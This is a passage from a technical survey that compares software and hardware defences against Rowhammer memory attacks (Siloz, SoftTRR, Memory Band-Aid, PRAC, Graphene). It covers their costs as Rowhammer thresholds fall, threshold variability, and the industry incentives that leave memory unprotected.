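Siloz does not protect programs inside the same virtual machine from each other. It may make such attacks easier, because it packs a customer's data into fewer subarrays. Memory makers' repairs can also put data outside its group, if a chip replaces a faulty row with a spare in a different subarray. Tests showed no sign of this, and Siloz could stop using the affected rows. An earlier study found that repairs affected about 0.15% of rows.

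A more basic problem, reported two years later in *ColumnDisturb* (Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues, 2025), is that repeatedly opening one row, or keeping it open, can flip bits in as many as three subarrays. The tests covered 216 DDR4 chips and four HBM2 chips. The paper explains that in the usual design for dense memory, neighbouring subarrays share half of their bitlines, the wires that run along each column of cells, through the amplifiers between them. Loughlin and colleagues (2021) had described subarrays as electrically isolated on the grounds that they do not share bitlines.

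This effect is much slower than Rowhammer. In all but one module, normal DDR4 refresh would have restored the cells before any bits flipped. The effect is therefore a minor threat to Siloz today, but Yüksel and colleagues found newer chips more vulnerable and expect the trend to continue.

An operator could leave an empty group between virtual machines. That would increase the 160-GiB machine's memory needs by less than 1%, but a machine with three groups would need a fourth. *ColumnKeeper* (2026) looks for more efficient remedies.

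### How SoftTRR refreshes page tables

SoftTRR protects only page tables, the usual target of attacks that take over a machine. Unlike Siloz, it protects them against programs on the same machine. Zhang and colleagues wrote it as a module of about 2,320 lines that an administrator can load into Linux without changing the rest of the kernel, the core of the operating system.

Software cannot count activations, so SoftTRR makes the processor report when a program uses memory close to a page table. It works as follows:

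1. SoftTRR finds all pages stored within six rows of a page table and marks them with a bit that Linux does not otherwise use.
2. When a program next uses a marked page, the processor interrupts it and passes control to the kernel. SoftTRR adds one to a counter for the threatened row, removes the mark and lets the program continue.
3. A timer restores the marks every millisecond.
4. When a row's counter reaches two, SoftTRR reads the row from DRAM, which recharges it, and resets the counter.

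The timer's interval comes from the speed of an attack. Zhang and colleagues assumed that flipping a bit takes at least 20,000 activations in total, at about 50 nanoseconds each:

20,000 × 50 ns = 1 millisecond.

SoftTRR was tested on three older Intel machines, one with DDR4 memory and two with DDR3. On each machine, page tables were put in 50 places known to be vulnerable to bit flips. Each place was then attacked for an hour, and no bits flipped.

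SoftTRR slowed a desktop with an Intel Core i7-7700K by 0.83% on average in a standard set of processor benchmarks, and by 2.5% in the worst one. In a second set, which also tested memory, disk and network use, the average slowdown was 0.24%. SoftTRR used less than 600 kibibytes of memory while the computer ran as a busy web server for an hour.

### Can software refresh rows in time?

SoftTRR works only if its timer runs on schedule. The Siloz paper describes a trial of a similar routine for refreshing extended page tables, scheduled to run every millisecond. On the test server, the gap between refreshes was sometimes longer than 32 milliseconds. An attacker could make about 640,000 activations in 32 milliseconds, 32 times as many as SoftTRR allows for.

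Running the routine directly from the processor's timer interrupt did not solve the problem, because Linux sometimes delayed or dropped the interrupts. The researchers also had to turn off features that save power on idle cores. They chose guard rows for Siloz instead. These findings are compatible with SoftTRR's results, which came from tests on desktops and a laptop, because a server has many more cores and tasks that can delay a timer.

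Lower thresholds leave even less time to stop an attack. A double-sided attack on DDR5 memory with a threshold of 5,000 takes about 0.46 milliseconds, so SoftTRR's timer would have to run more than twice as often. The extra interruptions would probably slow the computer down more.

SoftTRR also needs a map from memory addresses to physical rows, which someone has to work out for each type of machine. It cannot detect memory accesses by devices such as network cards, because those accesses do not go through the processor's page tables. ANVIL, an earlier defence that looked for suspicious numbers of cache misses, could not detect them either.

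Loughlin and colleagues proposed in 2021 that processor makers add an instruction that refreshes a chosen row. Only the operating system could use it, because an attacker could otherwise hammer rows with it. The instruction would make each refresh reliable, but the operating system would still have to run it on time.

### How fast may a program use memory?

*Memory Band-Aid* (Fiedler, Juffinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting how much data each untrusted thread can fetch from each bank, so that the thread cannot activate any row often enough to flip a bit. A thread is a sequence of instructions that a processor core runs, and one program may have several. The defence does not need to identify which rows are in danger. Unlike BreakHammer, which throttles threads that trigger many protective refreshes, it limits every untrusted thread from the start.

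The limit depends on the threshold and on how many rows an attacker has to hammer. Fiedler and colleagues use published measurements from ten DDR4 modules, in which the lowest count that flipped a bit was 7,000 activations per aggressor row. They assume that TRR stops simple attacks, which forces an attacker to hammer at least nine rows in the same bank. Within a 64-millisecond refresh window, the attack then needs

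9 × 7,000 = 63,000 activations,

or about one per microsecond. An unrestricted bank can handle roughly 20 times as many. Each access fetches 64 bytes, so the thread must stay below

63,000 × 64 bytes ÷ 64 ms ≈ 60 MiB per second from each bank.

Fiedler and colleagues suggest a limit of 50 MiB per second per bank, which holds each of the nine rows to about 5,800 activations. A program that spreads its accesses over 64 banks could still fetch 3.1 GiB per second. The limit would also slow the Phoenix attack far below the speed it needs to work. A thread could make about three activations per bank in a DDR5 refresh interval, while one version of Phoenix needs at least 38.

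The limit depends heavily on the assumption about TRR. If an attacker could succeed with only two aggressor rows, the limit would have to fall to 13 MiB per second for each bank, or about 0.8 GiB per second across 64 banks.

Fiedler and colleagues also give a formal argument for the limit. Suppose a cell starts with charge c, loses an amount e through normal leakage during the window, and loses a further amount d with each nearby activation. If the controller allows at most L activations in the bank, the remaining charge is at least

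c − e − dL.

The bit is safe if this stays above the level at which it flips. The order of the accesses does not matter, so an attacker cannot get around the limit with a new pattern. But the operator has to choose L correctly, and minimum counts vary over time and between modules. The analysis also leaves out RowPress, a related effect in which a row disturbs its neighbours by staying open for a long time.

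The limit applies to each thread separately, so several threads hammering one bank together would have a larger combined allowance. Fiedler and colleagues say nobody has yet demonstrated such an attack.

### What Memory Band-Aid costs today and what it might cost

Current AMD processors and Intel Xeons can limit a thread's or core's memory bandwidth, but the limit covers all banks together. An attacker could use the whole allowance on one bank, so the operating system has to set the total to what is safe for a single bank. Fiedler and colleagues did this with 171 lines of changes to the Linux kernel, which apply the limit while a user's program runs and lift it while the kernel runs.

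They tested two AMD and two Intel machines with 17 desktop benchmarks, mostly image editing. To estimate the effect of separate limits for each bank, they raised the overall limit to the sum of those limits and repeated the tests.

| Processor | Tightest usable limit today | Extra running time, measured | Stops the attacks considered? | Extra running time, projected with per-bank limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
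| AMD Ryzen 7700X | 128 MiB per second | 431% | mostly | 9.4% |
| AMD Epyc 8024P | 128 MiB per second | 389% | mostly | 6.7% |
| Intel Xeon 4514Y | 10% of bandwidth | 157% | no | 0% |
| Intel Xeon 4410T | 10% of bandwidth | 119% | no | 0% |

On the AMD machines, the limit was tight enough to prevent attacks with 19 aggressor rows on all ten DDR4 modules, and attacks with nine rows on nine of them. The researchers measured how fast a test loop could access memory and compared the result with the modules' minimum counts, but did not try to flip bits. On the Intel machines, the loop still reached more than 60,000 accesses per row, so owners would lose more than half their machines' speed without getting adequate protection.

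The AMD averages combine very different slowdowns for individual programs. On the Ryzen, a program that converts drawings to images took 60% longer, while GNU Octave, which performs numerical calculations, took 274 seconds instead of 5.6. Starting the Chrome browser and loading a page took 7.4 times as long.

The projections look much better, but they assume that programs spread their accesses evenly over the banks. A program that concentrates on a few banks would reach those banks' limits sooner. Even under that assumption, Octave took about twice as long on the Ryzen, which would fail Microsoft's requirement that no program slow down far more than the others.

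The projections also use a looser limit than the worked example's 50 MiB per second for each bank. They allow 128 MiB per second, which is enough to activate each of nine rows about 14,900 times. The Ryzen's test loop reached only 9,100 activations per row under the same setting, possibly because AMD's limiter also counts the commands that clear data from the cache. A new limiter that counted only memory reads would allow all 14,900, which is safe for only seven of the ten modules. Under the 50 MiB limit, a program on the Ryzen would get 3.1 GiB per second in total instead of 8, so the average slowdown would probably exceed 9.4%.

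Operators can reduce the slowdown by limiting only code they do not trust, such as the processes in which a browser runs web pages. Other programs may even speed up because they face less competition for memory. But on current AMD processors, a trusted thread can also slow down if it shares a core with a limited one. In one test on the Ryzen, such a thread ran six times slower.

### Which software defence is worth using?

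| Defence | Average benign slowdown | Memory lost | What stays unprotected | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siloz | within 0.5% of normal | 0.024%, plus unused space in groups | programs inside the same virtual machine | the hypervisor |
| SoftTRR | 0.2 to 0.8% | under 0.6 MiB | everything except page tables | a loadable kernel module |
| Memory Band-Aid on current AMD processors | about 400% | none | attacks that get past TRR with few rows, or that use several threads | the kernel |
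| Memory Band-Aid with per-bank limits | 0 to 9.4% (projected) | none | the same | the kernel and the processor |

For a cloud provider that rents out large virtual machines, Siloz is the best value. It stops customers from hammering each other's memory, and it is implemented in the hypervisor, which the provider already controls. A customer who runs untrusted code inside a virtual machine would need another defence.

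SoftTRR makes more sense on a desktop, where the worst outcome is a program taking over the operating system. But an attacker could still corrupt other data, such as a cryptographic key or the weights of an AI model. The doubts about its timer also make it hard to recommend for busy servers.

Memory Band-Aid is too slow for general use on current hardware, though an owner might accept it temporarily for a few untrusted programs after an attack on a particular machine becomes public. The faster version needs new processors, so it loses the main advantage of software, which is protecting machines already in use.

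None of the three papers reports production use. Zhang and colleagues describe SoftTRR as a prototype, and Fiedler and colleagues call their implementation a proof of concept. Siloz came closest to a realistic deployment, because it was tested on a server modelled on a major cloud provider's configuration and its code was released.

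## How does the cost change from one memory generation to the next?

Memory Band-Aid's speed limit, SoftTRR's timer and Graphene's table all depend on the Rowhammer threshold. Halving the threshold doubles the cost of some defences and hardly changes the cost of others. The best choice of defence therefore depends on future thresholds, and researchers and memory makers disagree about what those will be.

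### How far has the threshold fallen?

Counted double-sided throughout, the threshold has fallen about 14-fold since 2014. The 139,000 measured on DDR3 memory that year is a single-sided figure, equivalent to

139,000 ÷ 2 = 69,500.

*Spatial Variation-Aware Read Disturbance Defenses* (Yağlıkçı, Tuğrul and colleagues, 2024) also cites a 2020 study's figure of 69,000 for DDR3 chips, which supports the conversion.

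| Memory | Published threshold | Double-sided equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| DDR3, 2014 | 139,000 (single-sided) | about 69,500 |
| Low-power DDR4 for mobile devices, 2020 | 4,800 (double-sided) | 4,800 |
| DDR5, recent tests | 5,000 to 12,000 (double-sided) | 5,000 to 12,000 |

Olgun, Tuğrul and colleagues report in *ABACuS* that the number of row activations needed to flip a bit fell more than 100-fold in under a decade. Their first figure, 139,000, is for hammering one aggressor row. The second, 9,600, is the total for two aggressor rows activated 4,800 times each. The last, below 1,000, comes from RowPress, which keeps rows open for longer.

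A new generation also changes how much time an attacker has. DDR5's refresh window is half as long as DDR4's, so about 620,000 activations of a bank fit into it instead of 1.4 million. At the same threshold, Graphene needs about half as many entries per bank. But DDR5 chips can have 32 banks where DDR4 chips have 16, so Graphene's total storage hardly changes.

### What happens when the threshold halves?

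The cost of random sampling doubles. PARA selects one activation in every T ÷ 20, where T is the threshold. If banks share their 240-nanosecond stalls, a bank under constant load needs extra time equal to

240 ÷ (46 × T ÷ 20) ≈ 104 ÷ T.

The overhead is 3.5% at a threshold of 3,000 and 7% at 1,500. At 100 it is 104%, so the memory bank would do less than half its normal work.

Faster refresh scales in a similar way, but it is already impractical as the only defence at today's thresholds. The memory must refresh every row before an attacker can activate both neighbours T times, and those activations take 2 × T × 46 nanoseconds. A full round of refresh commands takes about 3.36 milliseconds. At a threshold of 10,000, programs could use the memory for only 0.92 milliseconds between rounds, or 21% of the time. Each further halving of the threshold roughly halves that share. Tripling the refresh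 rate to stop Phoenix takes up far less of the memory's time, but it relies on TRR to stop simpler attacks.

Graphene needs an entry for every row that could reach half the threshold, so halving the threshold doubles the number of entries. Its storage slightly less than doubles, because each count needs one bit fewer.

Simulations by Vittal and colleagues showed that PRAC's slowdown of ordinary programs hardly changes as the Rowhammer threshold falls, because the slowdown comes from the longer row timing. PRAC's counters shrink by about one bit per row each time the threshold halves. However, the chip has to send alerts sooner, so an attacker can take up more of the memory's time.

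The cost of isolation depends on how far the disturbance reaches, and little on how many activations it takes to flip a bit. Siloz would need the same guard rows at a threshold of 100 activations as at 10,000. It would have to reserve more memory if newer chips disturbed rows further away, or if flips across subarrays became common enough to require empty groups.

The table marks published figures with p. The letter c marks figures calculated from published timings and formulas, or carried over from another threshold.

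| Defence and cost | 10,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster refresh alone: memory time left for programs | 21% (c) | 7.6% (c) | 2.7% (c) | 0.3% (c) |
| PARA: time added under constant load | 1.0% (c) | 3.5% (p) | 10% (c) | 104% (c) |
| Graphene: entries per bank | 125 (c) | 416 (p) | 1,250 (c) | 12,500 (c) |
| Graphene: storage per bank | 0.5 KB (c) | 1.6 KB (p) | 4.4 KB (c) | 39 KB (c) |
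| PRAC: average benign slowdown | 10% (c) | 10% (c) | 10% (c) | 10% (p) |
| PRAC: bank time lost under attack | 0.3% (c) | 0.9% (c) | 2.7% (c) | 26% (c) |
| Siloz: memory lost to guard rows | 0.024% (c) | 0.024% (c) | 0.024% (c) | 0.024% (c) |

The figures for PRAC under attack assume that the chip sends an alert 25 activations before the threshold and then receives four refresh commands. The 10% slowdown on benign workloads is probably too high for a busy server, but there is good evidence that it does not change across the table row.

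PRAC and PARA therefore change places at some point. In simulations by Taneja and Qureshi at a threshold of 3,000, PARA slowed ordinary programs by 4.4% and PRAC by 8.4%. If PARA's slowdown doubles with each halving, the two cost the same at a threshold of about

3,000 × 4.4 ÷ 8.4 ≈ 1,600.

### Can a tracker avoid doubling in size?

*CoMeT* (2024) tracks rows with a counting method called CountMin-Sketch, whose size does not have to grow as the threshold falls. The tracker has several sets of counters, each with its own hash function that assigns every row to one counter in the set. Each activation adds one to all of the row's counters. Because rows share counters, the tracker uses the lowest of a row's counters as its estimate of that row's activations. As in Graphene, the estimate can be too high but never too low.

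In their survey, Kim and colleagues calculate the error for a tracker with four sets of 2,048 counters. If a bank activates rows without pause for a whole refresh window, the chance that the tracker overestimates a row's count by more than 592 is at most 6.25%. An error of 592 is tolerable when the threshold is several thousand, but at a threshold of 1,000, the tracker might refresh the neighbours of rows that a program has barely used. Designers can thus keep the tracker small if they accept unnecessary refreshes.

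ABACuS saves space by sharing each counter across banks. Memory controllers spread neighbouring data over many banks but usually put it at the same row address in each, so a program tends to activate those rows about equally often. ABACuS keeps one counter for all of them, which tracks the highest activation count among them. It is designed for thresholds as low as 125 and takes up 22.7 times less chip area than Graphene. It still needs more counters as the threshold falls, but it starts with far fewer than Graphene.

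The location of the tracker matters as much as the method. Kim and colleagues estimate that at a threshold of 4,800, a table like Graphene's would take up 492 to 984 square micrometres per bank on a processor, while PRAC's counters would take up 4,985 on a memory chip. Below a threshold of 628, even the table on the processor would be larger than PRAC's counters, which use dense DRAM cells and do not have to store row addresses.

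If a memory maker put the same table in the DRAM chip, it would take up at least 136,670 square micrometres, because DRAM manufacturing is poorly suited to the fast memory that trackers use. This figure is uncertain because the paper mentions scaling the area of such memory by a factor of ten, while the areas it lists imply a factor of nearly 280. Even with a factor of ten, the table would at best match the area of PRAC's counters, so a precise tracker inside the memory chip has no clear area advantage over PRAC at today's thresholds.

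### Will thresholds fall below 1,000?

Many academic designs assume that the Rowhammer threshold, the number of activations needed to flip a bit, will keep falling. ABACuS targets a threshold of 125, and Canpolat and colleagues evaluate defences at thresholds down to 20. The assumption is based on the long-term trend. Manufacturers keep shrinking memory cells, and Yağlıkçı and colleagues note that chips from 2018 to 2020 can flip bits after about a tenth as many activations as chips from 2012 and 2013.

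According to Taneja and Qureshi, however, Microsoft's Sigries team wrote that memory makers expect thresholds to stay at a few thousand or more. Taneja and Qureshi add that DDR5 measurements since 2020 have shown no further fall. Kim and colleagues also give 4,800 as the lowest threshold observed and describe 628 as extreme.

For memory on sale today, the measurements support the industry's view. The evidence that the decline has stopped is weaker, because the 4,800 figure came from mobile memory and the newer range comes from main memory for desktops and servers. The forecast also comes from the companies that make the chips, and Taneja and Qureshi cite no data behind it. Two members of the Sigries team, Saroiu and Wolman, wrote in 2023 with Loughlin and colleagues that thresholds were decreasing in newer DRAM. Both statements can be true if the decline is slowing.

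Part of the disagreement is about whether to count RowPress. With it included, researchers have already measured thresholds below 1,000. Taneja and Qureshi exclude it because the memory controller can limit it by closing rows sooner. A threshold measured with short activations is unreliable for a controller that keeps rows open for a long time.

Ordinary programs may also set a practical lower limit on the threshold. The busiest row in Microsoft's study received 583 activations in a refresh window, so a chip with a threshold of a few hundred could corrupt data without any attack. A memory maker could hardly sell such a chip without a strong built-in defence. Even current chips may be at some risk. Loughlin and colleagues wrote that activation rates in some commodity workloads already exceeded Rowhammer thresholds, and Kim and colleagues say that ordinary programs can flip bits under special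 circumstances.

### How the forecast changes the cheapest choice

If Rowhammer thresholds stay at a few thousand, a filter in the memory controller, such as FiRM-P, is the strong hardware defence that slows programs least. FiRM-P slowed no simulated program at a threshold of 3,000, whereas PRAC would slow a busy server by several percent to protect against lower thresholds that memory may never reach.

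At a threshold of 1,000 activations, FiRM-P would lose much of this advantage. Clearing the counters can let an attacker make twice as many activations as the limit allows, so the limit for each region would have to be below 500. An average region in the simulated workloads received 474 activations per window, so many ordinary programs would trigger random selection unless the designers used about three times as many counters. MIRZA avoids the doubling by clearing its counters in step with refresh. Its average slowdown at this threshold was only 0.36%, but it requires a change to the DDR5 standard.

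At a threshold of 100, exact counters in the DRAM have the strongest case. Graphene would need about 30 megabytes of searchable memory for a processor with 768 banks, and PARA would more than halve the speed of a busy bank. PRAC's slowdown would be about the same as today, and its faster variant, Chronus, would have a smaller one. In *DiscoRD*, Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2026) simulated Chronus at thresholds from 1,024 down to 20. Its overhead was already very low at most of them, and they saw substantial room for improvement only at 64 or below.

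Operators can correct a wrong forecast more easily if the defence is in the memory controller, because they can change its settings. For example, they could reconfigure FiRM-P from a threshold of 3,000 to 2,000, at an average slowdown of 0.5%. PRAC's counters, however, have to be built into the memory chip from the start.

### Why a single threshold is unsafe

Whatever the trend, an operator needs to know the threshold of the memory in the machine. The DRAM standards do not specify it and manufacturers do not disclose it, so somebody has to measure it. Olgun and colleagues show that a single measurement is unreliable because the result changes from one test to the next.

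The researchers tested 212 DDR4 chips from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, with refresh turned off so that TRR could not interfere. They measured the thresholds of 317,985 rows, 1,000 times each. In one bank, the lowest threshold of any tested row was 7,200 in the 100th measurement and 8,250 in the 182nd. Within each bank, the smallest result was between 5.1% and 21% below the largest, and the average difference was 9.9%. The largest change in any bank was therefore 21%, although the paper's abstract describes the change as "at least 21%". A 21% safety margin is the smallest that would have covered all the flips in the test, and the researchers say that a reliable margin is probably larger.

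Switching off the weakest rows would not solve the problem, because different rows can be weakest at different times. One row had the lowest threshold in its bank in 498 measurements but the 213th lowest in another measurement. Testing every row thousands of times under different conditions could take months, while manufacturers normally test a chip for seconds or minutes.

Error correction can catch some of the flips that a measurement misses. Olgun and colleagues modelled a code that corrects one flipped bit in each 136-bit block, combined with a defence based on a single measurement. They assumed that an attacker continuously hammers every row in a bank and that the memory repairs stored errors about every 65 hours. In the worst module, an uncorrectable error occurred after 14,200 hours (about 19 months) on average. The average rose to 18.4 million hours (about 2,100 years) if the system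 gave each row a much larger safety margin after its first flip.

These estimates also depend on temperature. For one module, the model predicted that uncorrectable errors would occur about twelve times as often at 80 °C as at 50 °C. An operator who tests memory in a cool laboratory could therefore overestimate its safety in a hot server.

### What a safety margin costs

With a margin of 21%, an operator who measures a threshold of 3,000 has to set the defence for

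3,000 × 0.79 = 2,370.

With the margin, PARA would select rows 27% more often, which would raise its average slowdown from 4.4% to about 5.6%. Graphene would need about 527 entries per bank instead of 416. PRAC's timing overhead would not change, and FiRM-P's slowdown would probably stay below the 0.5% simulated at 2,000.

The same margin reduces performance more at very low thresholds. In the simulations by Olgun and colleagues, the reduction was 8% with PARA at a threshold of 32, and 3% with Chronus at a threshold of 20.

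### What defences save by treating rows differently

Most rows are much stronger than the weakest one, so a defence set for the weakest row does a lot of unnecessary work. Yağlıkçı and colleagues tested 144 DDR4 chips and found that thresholds within a single subarray varied by an order of magnitude. Their mechanism, Svärd, supplies an existing defence with the vulnerability of each potential victim row, so that the defence can act less often for strong rows.

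In simulations with 120 memory-heavy workload mixes, adding Svärd to PARA made the system 1.57 times as fast as with PARA alone. Across five defences, the speedup ranged from 1.03 to 2.76 times. Large speedups are possible only when the defence already slows the system a lot. At a threshold of 3,000, PARA slows programs by only 4.4%, so removing its whole overhead could not make them 1.57 times as fast.

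The results from *DiscoRD* allow a rough estimate for current memory. About 90% of rows in a single measurement had thresholds at least 1.5 to 2 times the lowest. To allow for changes over time, Olgun and colleagues treated only 80% of rows as strong and kept the 21% margin for the rest. If programs use all rows equally, PARA's refresh rate relative to a design without a margin would be between

0.2 ÷ 0.79 + 0.8 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.65 and 0.2 ÷ 0.79 + 0.8 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.79.

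Treating rows differently, instead of using the margin on every row, would reduce PARA's slowdown at a threshold of 3,000 from 5.6% to about 2.9 to 3.5%. The benefit grows as thresholds fall. In the team's simulations, performance improved over using the margin everywhere by up to 32% with PARA at a threshold of 32, and by up to 8% with Chronus at a threshold of 20.

This saving depends on finding the weak rows. Their location rarely helps, because Yağlıkçı and colleagues found a good correlation between location and vulnerability in only four of 15 modules. A single test also misses weak bits. When Olgun and colleagues hammered all the tested rows at the level that 90% of them should withstand, 48.1% of the vulnerable bits in one module appeared only after the first round. In their model, error correction would fail after an average of 623 hours (26 days) if every round continued to reveal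 a new vulnerable bit, but after 7.25 million hours if only one round in 100 did. Testing therefore has to continue until new weak bits become rare, and the operator could spread it over the machine's working life.

The system also has to store the test results. A plain list with one bit per row would take about one megabyte per 32-gigabyte memory channel, or 12 megabytes for a 12-channel processor. A more compact record is possible, but FiRM-P needs only 0.27 megabytes in total for the same processor. At today's thresholds, row-by-row testing therefore makes the most sense for operators who already use a defence that refreshes constantly, such as PARA.

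## Why are known defences left out or switched off?

Overhead explains why some defences are rejected. PRAC would probably slow a busy server by 5 to 8%, so an operator with 10,000 busy servers would need more than 500 extra ones to do the same work. But companies also pass over defences with less overhead. Intel's pTRR adds very little memory traffic, yet on some desktop machines the owner may have to switch it on. Taneja and Qureshi write that many servers still ship without any Rowhammer defence in the processor.

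Slowdown only partly explains why defences are left out or switched off. The companies that would have to build a defence often gain little from it, and buyers cannot easily check whether a machine has a good one. The benefit is also hard to estimate, because as of 2025 researchers knew of no attack outside academia.

### Who pays for a defence, and who benefits?

PRAC works only if the DRAM maker gives up chip area, the processor maker supports the feature and the operator accepts the slowdown. If any of the three companies declines, the others' efforts provide no protection. Much of the benefit goes to the operator's customers, whose data a malicious customer on the same machine could otherwise corrupt.

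In 2021, Loughlin and colleagues accused DRAM makers of having been unwilling for years to provide a comprehensive solution, "perhaps due to economic reasons". As a long-term measure, they wanted the largest memory buyers to press DRAM makers for precise information about their defences. Large buyers have some influence. Google worked with JEDEC and outside researchers to define PRAC, although the feature is optional.

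In its public account, each company favours a remedy in which it has a stake. In Intel's account from July 2026, Cojocar and Leong argue that outsiders cannot easily validate protections built entirely into DRAM, so these protections should be only one layer of defence. The attacks on TRR support that view. But Intel also sells processors with its own layers, pTRR and cryptographic ECC. Cojocar and Leong list added complexity as the only drawback of cryptographic ECC, but list both complexity and a performance impact for PRAC. They also ask researchers to involve computer makers and memory vendors, particularly when a problem depends on details outside Intel's control.

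Google promotes PRAC, a standard it helped to define, which would put the counters in memory chips that Google buys from other companies. Google also helped to write the Phoenix paper, which showed how weak the existing protection in DDR5 chips was. Several independent teams have defeated TRR, so these interests don't undermine the evidence against it, but they are a reason for caution about each company's preferred replacement.

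### What does the DDR5 standard leave open?

A processor maker cannot rely on PRAC because DDR5 memory does not have to include it. It could instead put a tracker in the controller and use DRFM, but DRFM and PRAC cannot run together. To give every customer strong protection, it might have to build and test both methods and use whichever suits the installed memory.

According to Cojocar and Leong, the standard also does not clearly define what a chip should do when a DRFM command reaches a bank that holds no row address for it to act on. One command covers eight or 32 banks, so some of them may have no recorded row when it arrives. A chip might do nothing in those banks or refresh rows it selects itself. A designer has to know which it does to guarantee a limit on activations, and the behaviour could differ between memory makers.

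Even the simpler RFM command has variants. With adaptive RFM, the controller can choose between several activation limits and so trade speed for protection. Cojocar and Leong note that this flexibility makes configuration more complex. A processor maker also has to test each extra setting with every supplier's chips.

The standard includes a mode for testing whether PRAC's counters work, but that mode is also optional. In *Six Years of Rowhammer*, Saroiu expects most or all DRAM to have PRAC soon, but notes that the specification leaves some questions unanswered. If the forecast is right, PRAC's optional status will matter less for new machines, but processor makers will still have to support PRAC and operators accept its slowdown.

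### What do hidden row layouts cost?

Memory makers scramble and repair rows without disclosing the layout, so a controller that refreshes the rows with neighbouring addresses may miss the real victims. Two consecutive addresses might belong to rows eight places apart, and some chips can replace faulty rows even after installation. This particularly affects pTRR, which has to identify the victim rows itself.

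DRFM avoids that mistake because the chip finds the neighbours. But secrecy still causes problems, as *The Price of Secrecy* (Saroiu, Wolman and Cojocar, 2022) showed for Nearby Row Refresh, a similar proposed command. Each refresh also activates the refreshed row, but the controller cannot count that activation because it does not know which rows the chip refreshed.

An attacker could use these uncounted activations to disturb rows further away. For memory with a threshold of 5,000, Saroiu and colleagues calculate that up to 996 can occur in a refresh window, too few to flip a bit on their own. At a threshold of 1,000, the number rises to 4,980, far more than enough. Semiconductor Engineering's *DRAM's Whac‑A‑Mole Security Crisis* reports that researchers have found the same weakness in DRFM. The command can also be set to refresh rows two or three places away, but that means more refreshes.

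Because the row layout is secret, the controller also cannot determine whether two busy rows lie on either side of one victim or far apart. It has to allow for the worse case by issuing protective refreshes at half the number of activations that a single aggressor would need to flip bits, which makes ordinary programs more likely to trigger them. With the layout, the controller could count the disturbance to each victim row directly.

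In a double-sided attack, the chip may also refresh the same victim twice, once for each aggressor. At a threshold of 5,000, Saroiu and colleagues calculate up to 498 redundant refreshes per window. If each takes as long as an ordinary activation, they use

498 × 46 ns ≈ 23 microseconds,

or 0.07% of a 32-millisecond window. At a threshold of 1,000, the share is still only 0.36%. Wasted refreshes are thus a weak argument for disclosure at present. The risk of refreshing the wrong row is a stronger one, as is the work that companies like Intel have to do to avoid it.

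Saroiu and colleagues give two reasons for the secrecy. DRAM makers fear revealing their designs to competitors and giving customers information they could use to decide whose chips are better. The first fear seems exaggerated, because a competitor can work out the layout with test equipment that costs several thousand dollars. Saroiu and colleagues also dismiss the second because they see no evidence that customers choose memory by the technical data that modules already report.

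That reply is less convincing. In the newest of three DDR4 manufacturing generations tested, one module from each major maker had its first bit flip after between 6,000 and 13,000 activations per aggressor row. Knowing a module's layout makes its threshold easier to measure, though the layout alone does not reveal it. A customer who could see a twofold difference between modules might well act on it.

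Disclosure would also create work for processor makers, whose controllers would have to store many different layouts and a list of exceptions for repaired rows. Saroiu and colleagues suggest that memory makers could reduce this work by leaving empty rows around the spares, or by using TRR to protect only the repaired rows. Semiconductor Engineering reports no sign that memory makers will publish their layouts.

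### Can buyers tell which memory is safe?

Buyers who cannot compare modules have little reason to pay more for a resistant one, so memory makers have little reason to offer one. Cojocar, Kim and colleagues wrote in *Are We Susceptible to Rowhammer?* (2020) that even cloud providers had no systematic way to test the memory in their servers. They developed a method for creating worst-case test conditions and applied it to three types of server from a major provider.

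Standard validation tests memory modules for faults other than Rowhammer. Cojocar and Leong describe checks that a module's configuration data is valid and that the machine starts and runs with it. A module with easily defeated TRR could pass both checks.

Testing for Rowhammer takes a lot of effort and special equipment. Google and the engineering company Antmicro built two open-source test boards, one for DDR5 server modules and one for the smaller modules in laptops and some workstations. The tester also needs to know which commands a real processor would send. The boards make research easier, but few buyers could run such tests on every model they buy.

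Intel now offers some of this work as a service to its customers. Under its Platform Memory Validation programme, independent laboratories assess memory modules for Rowhammer resistance on Intel machines. They also check that the modules comply with JEDEC's standards and work in the configurations Intel supports. Customers can use the results when they choose memory.

The programme could give memory makers a reason to compete on resistance, but Cojocar and Leong do not say which attacks a module must withstand or for how long. A module might pass partly because of pTRR, so the result would not necessarily apply to an AMD machine. Results can also go out of date, as DDR5's good early results did once Phoenix appeared. A useful certificate would have to specify the attacks and processor settings, and laboratories would have to repeat the tests when new attacks appear.

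### Why does old memory stay unprotected?

Even if every company agreed on PRAC, only new memory would have it. Google expects it in future versions of DDR5 and in LPDDR6, the next low-power memory for mobile devices.

A more permanent solution is still some years from production. Semiconductor Engineering explains that defects at the edges of a memory cell can trap electrons. Opening a row releases some of these electrons into silicon that neighbouring cells share, where they can change the charge in another cell. Several memory companies are researching cells with vertical transistors that don't share this silicon. Xi-Wei Lin of Synopsys, a chip-design software company, expects such cells to largely remove the Rowhammer effect.

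Operators have good reasons to keep old memory. In *Vistara*, Gholkar, Stojkovic and colleagues describe how Meta moves DDR4 modules from retired servers into new ones. They estimate that memory lasts seven to ten years and servers only three to five. The reused memory costs 13% as much per gigabyte as new memory.

Taneja and Qureshi cite this work for their prediction that unprotected DDR5 modules will have a long life. Meta's system reuses only DDR4, so the prediction is an extrapolation. It is plausible because a DDR5 module bought in 2026 would, by Meta's estimate, last until some time between 2033 and 2036.

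Reused memory gets a new controller, which is a chance to improve its protection. Meta designed its own chip to connect the old modules, with error correction that can repair the failure of a whole memory chip. Meta could in principle add a tracker as well, but DRFM arrived only with DDR5, so a DDR4 controller would need the hidden layout to identify the victim rows itself.

Meta's system also shows that operators accept some kinds of overhead. The reused memory has about 60% more latency than the server's main memory and roughly a tenth of its bandwidth. Meta accepts this because the reused memory holds data that programs seldom use and the savings are easy to measure. A Rowhammer defence has no comparable saving to offset its overhead.

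### How real is the risk?

*FLIPPYRAM* (Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues, 2026) was the first large study of how many computers in ordinary use are vulnerable to Rowhammer. The researchers handed out USB drives with an automatic test at conferences and universities, and advertised the test online. Between December 2024 and June 2025, they collected 1,006 datasets from 822 machines. Bits flipped in 126 datasets (12.5%), which came from 93 machines (11.3%).

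| Memory and processor | Datasets | Datasets with bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| DDR3, Intel | 286 | 80 (28%) |
| DDR3, AMD | 15 | 2 (13%) |
| DDR4, Intel | 365 | 43 (12%) |
| DDR4, AMD | 137 | 1 (0.7%) |
| DDR5, all processors | 83 | 0 |

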